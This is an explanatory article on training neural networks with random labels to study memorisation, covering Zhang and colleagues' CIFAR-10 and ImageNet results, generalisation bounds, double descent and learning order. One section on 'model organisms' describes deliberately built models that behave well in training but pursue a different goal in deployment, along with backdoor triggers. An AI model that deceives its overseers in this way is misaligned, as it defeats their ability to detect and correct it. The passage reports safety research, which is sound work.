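# Training neural networks on random labels to study how they store information

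## What random-label training is and why researchers use it

Random-label training means training a neural network on inputs whose labels are drawn at random once and then kept fixed. A photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck", and the next frog "ship". Because no rule connects the pictures to the labels, the network can get its training examples right only by storing them in some form. This lets researchers study how networks store information in a case where they know exactly what there is to store. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known example, and it showed that standard image classifiers fit random labels about as easily as real ones.

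### A classifier and its training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to a class. Much of the work on random labels uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplane, bird, cat, frog and truck. Each photograph has a label, which is the name of its class. Gradient descent, explained below, adjusts the network to fit the 50,000 photographs in the training set. Another 10,000 photographs form the test set. They play no part in the adjusting, so they show how well the network does on new pictures.

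A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, enters the network as 3,072 numbers, which the network processes in layers. A very simple classifier needs only one MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. This layer multiplies the 3,072 numbers by a matrix of weights to get, say, 512 sums, and sets every negative sum to zero. Then it multiplies the 512 results by a second matrix to get ten scores, one per class. Each of the 512 units in the middle is a neuron, which computes a weighted sum and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The weights are the network's parameters, and this network has 3,072 × 512 + 512 × 10 of them, about 1.6 million. Most real image classifiers instead use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the whole picture, but their training works the same way.

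A last step turns the ten scores into probabilities. The loss measures how wrong these probabilities are, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. With base-2 logarithms, a network that spreads its probability evenly over the ten classes has a loss of log2(10), about 3.32 bits, on every picture, while one that puts all its probability on the correct label has a loss of zero.

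Gradient descent is the procedure that reduces the loss. For each parameter, the computer works out how the loss would change if that parameter were slightly larger. It then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this for each batch of pictures in turn (128 is a common batch size). A full pass through the training set is called an epoch, and training often takes dozens of them.

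A network generalises if it gives right answers on the test set, and interpolates if it fits every training example without error. Many networks do both, so it's easy to take interpolation as a sign of generalisation.

### A list of 166,100 bits

Suppose a researcher replaces each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels with the roll of a fair ten-sided die. Each roll carries log2(10) bits of information, so the full list of labels holds 50,000 × log2(10), or about 166,100 bits (21 kilobytes).

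Once a network has been trained on this list until it interpolates, anyone who has the pictures and the trained network can rebuild the list by running the pictures through it. The pictures contain no information about the dice rolls, so the 166,100 bits must be in the parameters, at roughly a tenth of a bit for each of the 1.6 million weights in the small classifier above. The loss gives the same figure, since it falls from about 3.32 bits per picture to zero, a total of 166,100 bits over 50,000 pictures. If language models are any guide, the classifier could store more than this. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured their capacity, meaning the largest amount of arbitrary information that a network stores under a given training procedure, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

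A list of the real labels is about as long as a list of random ones, but someone who can recognise frogs and the other objects in the pictures could fill in nearly all of it by looking. A network that fits the real labels therefore needs some ability to recognise those objects, plus a store of exceptions, and nobody knows in advance how many bits either takes. Random labels can't be worked out from the pictures, so a network that fits them has to store them all.

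If new pictures are also given random labels from ten equally likely classes, any class the network predicts has a one in ten chance of matching, so the best possible expected accuracy is 10%. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the general ceiling as 1/k for k classes. Chance typically moves a single result by 0.3 percentage points on a test set of 10,000. In a small experiment in *Towards Quantifying Intrinsic Generalization of Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), training on 1,000 handwritten digits gave about 90% accuracy on held-out digits with the real labels and the expected 10% with random ones.

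### Variants of the experiment

Researchers have randomised more or less everything that a training set contains, and each version takes something different away.

Randomising all the labels removes the link between picture and label but changes nothing else. The pictures still have edges and textures, and some of them still resemble each other. This structure still affects training. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) showed in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that the network's parameters align with the main directions in which the pictures vary, even though the labels are noise. The random labels also have to stay fixed during training, because the network would have nothing to memorise if they were redrawn every epoch.

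Label noise is a milder version of random-label training, in which only some labels are random or wrong. Zhang and colleagues replaced each label, with some probability p, by a class picked at random. At p = 50%, about 55% of the labels are still correct, because a random pick from the ten classes is right one time in ten. A network trained on these labels can learn what frogs look like, but it must separately store the frogs labeled "truck". Ordinary datasets also contain some labeling mistakes.

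Researchers can also randomise the pictures, which Zhang and colleagues did in three ways. Shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same order makes shapes unrecognisable to people but loses no information, so a rule that links pictures to labels still exists. Shuffling each picture differently leaves only its overall mix of colours. Replacing the pictures with pure noise removes all the information in them. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, use pictures of pure noise to check whether an effect they see with random labels depends on the structure of natural images.

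The counterpart for language models is a random string of tokens, the words or word fragments that these models read and write. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so each token serves as a label for the text that precedes it. Morris and colleagues made strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so the strings had no grammar, facts or stock phrases. Each token holds 11 bits of information, and each string holds 704.

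The simplest version uses no pictures or text. Each input is a pair of arbitrary symbols, and the output is an arbitrary label. For example, symbol 17 with symbol 402 gives label 9. Each symbol appears in many pairs, so neither symbol determines the label by itself and the network has to combine the two. The task is purely to look up each pair's label, as in a table.

In a recent variant, described in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) give every training picture a random label alongside its real one. They then attach an extra output, at any depth in the network, to predict the random label. This lets researchers run the random-label test on a network that is also learning a real task.

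### What people mean by "memorise"

The literature uses the word for at least three things, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

In work on random labels, memorising means fitting labels that are unrelated to the inputs. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) gives a working definition of memorisation as whatever networks do when trained on noise. This definition is convenient, but it leaves open whether networks do the same thing on real data, which Arpit and colleagues wanted to find out.

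Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, counts a label as memorised if the network would probably not give it had the example been missing from the training set. A memorised label can still be correct. Suppose only one training picture shows an ostrich from behind, with the label "bird". Without that picture, the network might class such a view as a horse. Feldman argues that memorising unusual examples like this helps, because similar ones may turn up later, and a learning procedure can't tell from one example whether it is a rare but useful case or a one-off. Random labels that a network has learned fit this definition of memorisation, because with ten classes the network would give a picture's label only one time in ten if the picture were left out of training, but gives it every time when the picture is included.

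For language models, "memorization" mostly means reproducing training text word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how often models do this. The usual test is to give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and see whether it reproduces the rest exactly. There are stricter versions, including one listed in the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) that counts a string only if it occurs in at most k training examples. *FictionalQA* (2025) stresses that word-for-word recall is different from knowing a fact, since a model often learns a fact without being able to recite any document that contains it.

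Predictable text can pass the word-for-word test without being memorised. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave an open language model, OLMo 2 32B, passages from Wikipedia and checked the next ten tokens. The model reproduced passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from inside it. The matches from outside can't be memorisation, so Cooper and colleagues argue that any claim of memorisation needs a comparison with similar text that the model never had in training. For random labels, researchers don't need to measure that baseline, because guessing among ten equally likely labels is right 10% of the time.

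Morris and colleagues handle the same problem by counting bits. They measure how much shorter the description of an example becomes when the trained model is available, then subtract the reduction that a good general model of the data would give anyway. A general model can't shorten the description of a random string, so any reduction from the trained model is memorisation.

These definitions share a core meaning, and "memorise" without a qualifier is best kept for it. A network memorises a training example when it gives the right output for that example even though no rule learned from other examples would produce that output.

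### Model organisms, old sense and new

In biology, a model organism is a species that scientists study closely in the hope that their findings will carry over to other species. Fruit flies and nematode worms are popular choices because they breed fast, have simple bodies and are cheap to keep by the thousand. Scientists have reason to expect findings in flies to carry over to humans, because the two share ancestors and therefore much of their genetic and developmental machinery.

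In AI safety, the phrase "model organism" has had a narrower meaning since 2023, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They proposed deliberately building models with dangerous failings, such as a model that behaves well during training and pursues a different goal once it is in use. They argued that a model skilled at deception will escape detection, so researchers have to start with models they have made deceptive themselves. They also ranked such models by realism, from a model that misbehaves because someone trained it to, which proves only that such behaviour is possible, to one that misbehaves despite training designed to prevent it. Later work uses the phrase in the same way. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, studies language models that become broadly harmful after extra training on narrowly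 harmful data.

A network trained on random labels is a model organism in the biologists' sense because it is small, inexpensive and easy to control. Unlike Anthropic's deceptive models, it isn't trained to behave badly, but it shares a useful feature with them: researchers know what the network contains because they put it there.

### Why noise, and why it might mislead

A large language model stores many facts and general skills in the same weights. This makes it harder for AI safety researchers to inspect a model for knowledge it should not have, or for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour. Knowing what a stored arbitrary association looks like inside a network would help. Random labels are a good place to start because researchers know exactly what the network has to store, and there is no generalisation to separate from it.

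Random-label experiments also take little computing time. Attri and Guth trained all 300 networks for their study in about 15 hours on a single graphics processor, which is within reach of a student.

But a network trained on noise has no pattern to learn, so it may work quite differently from one that has learned a pattern. Arpit and colleagues saw early signs of this. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starting points and recorded which examples it classified correctly. With real data, many examples were nearly always classified correctly and others nearly always incorrectly, as you would expect if some pictures fit a simple pattern and others don't. With noise, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They took this and similar results to suggest that networks probably do not memorise real data, or at least not in the way they must memorise noise.

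Random-label training may be relevant to language models because many of the facts they learn are arbitrary too. An athlete's name doesn't determine their sport, so the model has to store the link, much as it would store a random label. The comparison is imperfect because a name may hint at a country and a country at a sport, and the model sees the same fact in many different sentences. Random labels lack these hints and varied contexts. Attri and Guth leave open whether their findings extend to facts in language models.

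Biologists can cite common descent when they apply findings from flies to people. Networks trained on random labels have a similar link to networks that have learned something meaningful, since both use the same sorts of layers and are trained by gradient descent. Is that enough for findings about how many bits of noise fit into a parameter, or which layers hold them, to apply to both?

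## Fitting random labels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues compared learning with storing directly by training each of their networks on real labels and then again on random ones, with the same design, size and training settings. The networks fitted both kinds of label almost perfectly. This ruled out one common explanation of why neural networks generalise, but researchers still disagree about how much else it ruled out.

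### Five networks and two sets of labels

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used five networks with 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters. Two were plain MLPs, one with a single layer of 512 neurons and the other with three such layers. Two were small versions of the convolutional networks AlexNet and Inception. The fifth was the small Inception without batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep training steady. The table gives their accuracies when trained with no extra measures against overfitting.

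| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

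All five also reached 100% training accuracy on the real labels. Training accuracy is therefore nearly the same for a network that classifies six in seven new pictures correctly and one that does no better than chance.

ImageNet is a much harder test, with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its random labels hold about 12.8 million bits in total, 77 times as many as CIFAR-10's. Inception V3, a larger network, still got 95.20% of these labels right after training, while its test accuracy was 0.11%, where chance is 0.1%. With real labels, it reached 99.53% accuracy in training and 59.80% on the test set. Zhang and colleagues did not tune any settings for the random labels, and thought that doing so might raise the 95% to 100%.

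### Slower training and partly random data

Random labels slowed training. The loss stayed flat at first and then fell quickly, with no change to the training schedule. Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of random labels from none to all. The networks took longer to fit the labels as this proportion increased, but even with fully random labels they took no more than about four times as long.

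The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, including the wrong labels. Test error rose steadily with the noise and reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing, only when all the labels were random.

Inception also fitted all three kinds of randomised picture. When each picture had its pixels shuffled differently or was pure noise, the loss began to fall sooner than with real pictures and random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two pictures of noise are easier to give different labels because they differ more than two photographs of frogs do.

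### Regularisation doesn't explain the difference

Regularisation measures steer training away from complicated solutions. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the pictures, such as cropped or mirrored versions. If networks generalised because of these measures, test accuracy should collapse without them, and networks that use them should fail to fit random labels.

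Without regularization, test accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. On CIFAR-10, Inception scored 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay and 85.75% with neither. The choice of network mattered far more, since the one-layer MLP scored about 50% with or without weight decay. The drop was larger on ImageNet, from 77.84% with all three regularizers to 59.80% with none, but 59.80% is still about 600 times the accuracy of guessing. Data augmentation alone raised accuracy to 72.95%.

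Most networks also fitted random labels with regularisation switched on. With weight decay, Inception and the three-layer MLP still reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the one-layer MLP reached 99.21%, though AlexNet failed to converge. Inception reached 99.28% even when the images were flipped and rotated afresh each epoch, but it needed more epochs. On ImageNet, training accuracy on random labels was 91.18% with both dropout and weight decay. Zhang and colleagues used each network's default weight decay, so a stronger setting might well have stopped the other networks too. They showed that a network can memorise noise under ordinary regularisation, and that the same network generalises fairly well on real labels without any regularisation.

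### Why 2n + d weights are enough

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a quite small network can fit any labels whatsoever. For n different inputs of d numbers each, a two-layer network with 2n + d weights is enough. It uses ReLU neurons, the kind that sets negative sums to zero. The network computes

c(x) = w₁·max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ·max(a·x − bₙ, 0).

Here a is a list of d weights that all n neurons share. Multiplying each coordinate of an input by the matching weight in a and adding the results gives a single number, the input's projection. Each neuron j also has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ, so the network has 2n + d weights in total.

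In the proof, we first choose a so that no two inputs have the same projection. This is always possible, because two different inputs have the same projection only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them, and a random direction almost never is. We then sort the inputs by projection and place one threshold just below each, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < …. The first input then activates only the first neuron, the second activates the first two, and so on. So we can choose w₁ to get the first label right, then w₂ to get the second right without changing the output for the first, and continue to the last.

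Suppose that three inputs have projections 1, 2 and 3, that the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and that the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The output weights follow one at a time:

- Input 1: 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2.
- Input 2: 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, so 3 + 0.5w₂ = 0 and w₂ = −6.
- Input 3: 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1, so 5 − 9 + 0.5w₃ = 1 and w₃ = 10.

The network now outputs all three labels exactly. Its outputs between the three training inputs are a by-product of the fitting. A new input with projection 1.5 gets 2, and one with projection 2.5 gets −2, even though every label was 0 or 1.

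Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 pictures to 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 numbers. If we number the ten classes from 0 to 9, the construction needs 2 × 50,000 + 2,352 = 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in their smallest network. But the theorem doesn't limit how many bits each weight needs, and with 50,000 pictures projected onto one line, some weights would have to be extremely precise. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent would find weights that fit the labels, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

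### Rademacher complexity and an empty bound

Before these experiments, the standard explanation of generalisation was based on the size of the model class, the set of all functions a network can compute with some setting of its weights. A small class is unlikely to contain a function that fits thousands of examples by luck, so a function that does fit them has probably captured a real pattern.

Rademacher complexity makes "small" precise by measuring how well a class can fit coin flips. Take n pictures and a class H of functions h that answer +1 or −1. Flip a fair coin for each picture to get random labels σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1, and find the function in H that agrees with them best. The Rademacher complexity is the average score of this best function over all possible flips:

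R = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n)(σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) ].

Suppose the class contains only "always +1" and "always −1", and there are two pictures. Half the time the two coins agree, and one of the functions scores 1. Otherwise both functions score 0, so R = 0.5. With 50,000 pictures, R for the same class drops to about 0.004, because 50,000 coins almost always split nearly evenly between heads and tails. A class that can fit every possible list of labels has R = 1 for any number of pictures.

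A standard theorem turns R into a bound on test error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

For 50,000 pictures and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.02. Each of the two constant functions therefore has a test error within about 2.2 percentage points of its training error, which is useful to know even though both errors are high. For a class of functions that can fit any random labels, the theorem gives a test error of at most 0 + 1 + 0.02, or 102%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues used ten labels rather than two, but they expected networks to fit two random labels as well, which would make R close to 1.

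The same problem affects another measure of a class, its VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It also affects uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one training example is replaced. Uniform stability depends on the training algorithm and not on the labels, so it can't explain why only the network trained on real labels generalises.

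### What the experiment refuted

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain why it doesn't help to suppose that training reaches only a small part of the huge full class of functions. If the reachable functions formed a simple class, training error would be close to test error on any data. Random labels raise test error to 90%, so training error would also have been high, but it was almost zero.

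So the experiment refuted explanations that rest on the size of the model class alone, even if we count only the functions that training can reach. It did not refute the theorems behind them, which guarantee that small classes have small gaps between training and test error but do not determine whether a large class must do badly. The experiment also left open explanations that depend on the data or on the particular network that training produced. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the result similarly, as a sign that bounds based only on a network's architecture are too weak.

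In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) turned the experiment into a test for any proposed measure of generalisation, since a measure that gives the same value for real and random labels can't be a good one. The first version of the paper ended by arguing that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". The revision omits that sentence but still describes a full mathematical account as a challenge.

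### Shrinking the class further

After 2017, many researchers tried to save the classical approach by proving bounds for smaller classes of networks, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. These bounds still rely on uniform convergence, which requires training error to be close to test error for every function in the class at once.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that uniform convergence bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on different amounts of data from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, but two leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. The bounds depend on how far the weights move from their starting values, and this distance grew with the size of the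 training set. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

For three artificial problems, they then shrank the class as far as possible by keeping only the classifiers that gradient descent produces, all of which had test error below some small ε. Uniform convergence still gave a bound of at least 1 − ε, which is nearly useless. This requires that, for a typical training set, the class contain a classifier trained on other data that gets almost all of that set wrong despite its low test error. The decision boundary of such a classifier is simple overall but has small irregularities where that set's examples lie.

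This proof is about constructed problems, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) shows that it can explain good predictions in a simpler setting, but covers only linear models that fit the data exactly with small weights.

### When fitting noise does little harm

Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted thousands of wrong labels and still classified new pictures respectably, although textbooks used to treat a perfect fit to noisy data as a standard example of overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when linear regression can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. In linear regression, a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. With more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit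 the data perfectly. The paper studies the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

Suppose the data vary strongly in k directions and weakly in very many others. The strong directions carry the pattern, and the noise in the labels gets spread thinly over the weak ones. A new input has only a small component in each weak direction, so the stored noise barely affects its prediction. Up to a constant factor, the extra error from noise is the noise variance times

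k/n + n/R,

where R is now the effective number of weak directions (not the Rademacher complexity). If the weak directions all vary equally, R is simply how many there are. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, this comes to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With 2,000 weak directions the second term alone is 0.5, and fitting the noise does real damage. The weak directions must also add up to little variance in total, or they distort the pattern itself.

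This illustrates how one set of weights can hold both a useful rule and a list of exceptions. But Bartlett and colleagues say their assumptions don't hold for deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models, and they leave the extension to deep networks as an open problem. The size of the weights also doesn't reliably predict test error. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of linear models on MNIST, better preprocessing cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the norm of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

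### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured test error as they increased the size of decision trees, two-layer networks and random features models (linear models built on fixed random transformations of the input). Test error first fell and then rose, as textbooks describe. They used the term double descent for what happened next, when the error peaked around the size at which a model could just fit its training data and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

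The usual explanation for the peak is that a model barely large enough to fit the data can do so in very few ways, so fitting every wrong label distorts the function it learns. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother fit.

Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in modern deep networks in 2019, with label noise playing a large part. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), they saw it most clearly with added label noise, and less clearly when they stopped training early. The peak also grows with the share of wrong labels, as *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes in its account of their work. They proposed that the peak comes where the number of training examples is close to the largest number that the whole training procedure can fit. *Understanding the Double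 Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) explains that this lets double descent appear over training time as well as over model size, since longer training also lets a network fit more. (Morris and colleagues later made a similar comparison for language models, with capacity measured in bits.)

In an experiment similar to Zhang and colleagues', *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) reports that fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise recovered much of their test accuracy after they had fitted every wrong label. A peak can also occur without artificial noise, as *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

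Double descent shows that the number of parameters predicts test error poorly, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found, but how much double descent explains is less clear. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that the curve depends on measuring complexity by the number of parameters and is not expected to appear under common training practices such as early stopping.

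### Counting the bits in the trained network

Another family of bounds ignores the size of the class and looks at how compressible the trained network is. Before seeing the data, assign every possible function h a probability P(h), called a prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2n).

If the prior favours functions with short descriptions, a network that compresses to C bits has a prior probability P(h) of roughly 2^−C. PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the 1990s, extend this idea from a single network to a distribution over similar networks.

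A network that fits the random labels on CIFAR-10 has to store all 166,100 bits of them, so its file cannot be compressed below that size. The square root in the bound is then about 1.07. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative, as it should be for a network that misclassifies 90% of new images. If a network could fit the real labels and compress to 5,000 bits, its test error would be at most about 19%. Unlike Rademacher complexity, compressed size can therefore distinguish the two networks.

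*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues on these grounds that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. The bounds existed long before Zhang and colleagues' paper, and they pass the test that Zhang and colleagues later proposed. Wilson cites Dziugaite and Roy (2017), whose PAC-Bayes bound was informative for networks trained on structured MNIST data but not for those trained on noisy data. Later work by Lotfi and colleagues gave a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters.

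Wilson also argues that this behaviour is not unique to neural networks. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that predicts from similarity to known examples, can perfectly fit CIFAR-10 with partly random labels. It gets steadily worse on new pictures as the share of random labels grows, much as Zhang and colleagues' networks did. Even a polynomial of degree 150 can fit both a simple curve and pure noise, if training penalises the higher powers more heavily. All these models can fit anything, but they tend towards simple solutions when those fit the data.

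I find this convincing as a reply to the claim that no existing theory could separate real from random labels, but less complete as an explanation. The bound can certify a network that has already been trained and compressed, but it doesn't explain why training on photographs should produce a compressible network. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to compress better.

### Is the puzzle solved?

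In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues called the debate "far from settled". They object to how the word "simple" is used. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of models, and a theorem links it to a small gap between training and test error. Newer accounts treat it as a property of a single model, and how simple a model is depends on the language used to describe it. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds apply to single models. But these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data.

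In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) make this assumption explicit and prove what follows from it. They consider a network chosen at random from all those that fit the training data, without using gradient descent. If a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, then a network of width W and depth D chosen this way has a test error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and some constants. This is because a small network can be built into a large one in so many ways that the large networks that copy it vastly outnumber those that fit the data but generalise badly.

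The result suggests that gradient descent can find a network that generalises without a special bias towards such networks. It is less informative about noisy labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound becomes roughly Wε, so for a network of width W = 512 it is vacuous once more than about one label in 500 is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' networks still generalised fairly well with far more noise.

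It also leaves open why a small network can classify photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several answers, including that the world itself is simple and that people collect data in ways that make simple patterns easy to find. They also describe Batterman and Woodward's more modest proposal that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to learn. If so, the explanation may differ between kinds of data. There is some evidence for this from Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of standard ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but a poor match for tabular data.

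## How fast noise is learned and whether networks agree about it

By the end of training, a network trained on correct labels and one trained on 50,000 random labels both match every label in their training sets. They differ in how they learn those labels, and in how much two networks trained on the same data agree about new pictures.

### Patterns first, noise later

Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on held-out pictures throughout training. This accuracy peaked while the network's predictions still disagreed with many of the training labels, and then fell. The network first learned what the correctly labelled pictures have in common and stored the exceptions later.

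Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained an MLP with two layers of 512 neurons on MNIST after giving 40% of the digits a wrong label. After five epochs, the network gave the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled pictures and the wrong label it was trained on for at most 3%. Test accuracy peaked at 96.5% at about the same time. The network had stored half of the wrong labels by about epoch 20 and 90% by about epoch 45. By epoch 200, its test accuracy had fallen to 65.9%.

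Even a faint pattern seems to make labels easier to fit. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every digit a label drawn from the nine wrong classes, the network fitted 96% of the labels in 200 epochs, compared with 86% when the labels came from all ten classes. A label that is never right still carries information about the picture. The network used that information, since its test accuracy dropped to 0.5%, when guessing would give 10%.

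Fitting noise doesn't always reduce accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on a training set in which 20% of the pictures were cars with fixed random labels. Small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks were most accurate after they had fitted every car, and stopping their training early gained almost nothing. The fall in accuracy on MNIST therefore depends on the network as well as on the noise.

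### Why random labels take longer

For one simple kind of network, there is a mathematical account of the delay. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study very wide two-layer networks and train only the first layer. Let y be the list of training labels, written as numbers, and let H be a table that holds a similarity score for every pair of training pictures. After k steps of gradient descent with step size η, the loss is approximately

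½ ‖(I − ηH)ᵏ y‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. The list y splits into components along the eigenvectors of H, each of which is a particular pattern of labels across the training set. Every step multiplies the unfitted part of a component by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. If ηλ is 0.1, only 0.5% of the component remains after 50 steps. If ηλ is 0.001, 95% remains.

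Components with large eigenvalues assign similar labels to similar pictures. Similar pictures mostly have similar true labels too, so gradient descent fits true labels fast. Random labels spread evenly over all the components, including those that gradient descent fits very slowly. Arora and colleagues checked this on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR and found that true labels aligned much better with the top eigenvectors than random labels did.

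Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, offer a similar explanation for deeper networks. They trained VGG11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. With random labels, training had the same flat start as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Gu and Tresp call this the "hunting stage", and it did not occur with true labels. They suggest that similar pictures with the same label change a weight in similar ways, so the changes add up. With random labels, two similar frogs may change it in opposite ways, and the changes partly cancel. Gu and Tresp measured small gradients during the hunting stage, but the cancelling is their interpretation.

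### Easy examples and a shared order

If networks learn patterns first, then pictures that fit a pattern well should be easy for every network. Arpit and colleagues saw this in their one-epoch experiment with real data. With pictures of pure noise, the differences in difficulty between pictures were no larger than chance would produce. With real pictures and random labels, the differences were somewhat larger, so the pictures still contained something that all the networks could use.

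Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, tracked which ImageNet pictures 27 copies of a network had learned throughout training. At almost any point, either nearly all the copies had learned a given picture or nearly none had. The order in which networks learned the pictures also correlated strongly between different designs (0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much weaker AlexNet). When they shuffled the labels of a smaller set of mammal photographs, the common order disappeared, and each of 100 networks seemed to memorise the pictures in its own order.

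Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues explicitly disagree in *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021). They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels and measured, of the pictures that at least one network got right, the share that all five got right. This share was larger than it would be if the networks learned independently, though it grew more slowly than with true labels. Arpit and colleagues' result suggests that Pliushch and colleagues are right about a weak shared order of learning when the pictures are real. That order is much weaker than with true labels, and a study using a different dataset or a coarser measure could easily miss it.

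### Effective capacity and critical samples

Arpit and colleagues define the effective capacity of a training procedure as the set of functions it can reach on some dataset. The procedure includes the network's design, the learning rate and the number of epochs, so training for longer can enlarge the set. But the set includes functions reached on datasets with random labels, and its size doesn't depend on which dataset the network is actually trained on. The same objection applies to the size of the full model class.

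The critical sample ratio measures how complicated the learned function is. A picture is a critical sample if changing its pixel values by at most 0.3 each, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change the network's prediction. Nobody could see a change that small. The ratio is the share of pictures for which a search finds such a change. If it finds one for 2,000 of 10,000 pictures, the ratio is 0.2. A high ratio means that the boundaries between predicted classes run close to many pictures, as they must in a function that divides the space of pictures into many small regions.

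On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the ratio was higher for networks trained on noise than on real data. It rose during training in both cases. With partly random labels, it rose steeply as the network went from fitting the real labels to fitting the random ones. The search can miss changes, so the true ratios may be higher than those measured.

Dropout slows memorization of noise more than it slows learning of patterns. Zhang and colleagues had used standard settings, but Arpit and colleagues tried a wide range of strengths for several regularization methods. They compared how well each network fitted random labels with how well it classified held-out pictures after training on real labels. Dropout could greatly reduce the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on held-out pictures. It worked best when combined with adversarial training, which adds pictures slightly altered to fool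 the network.

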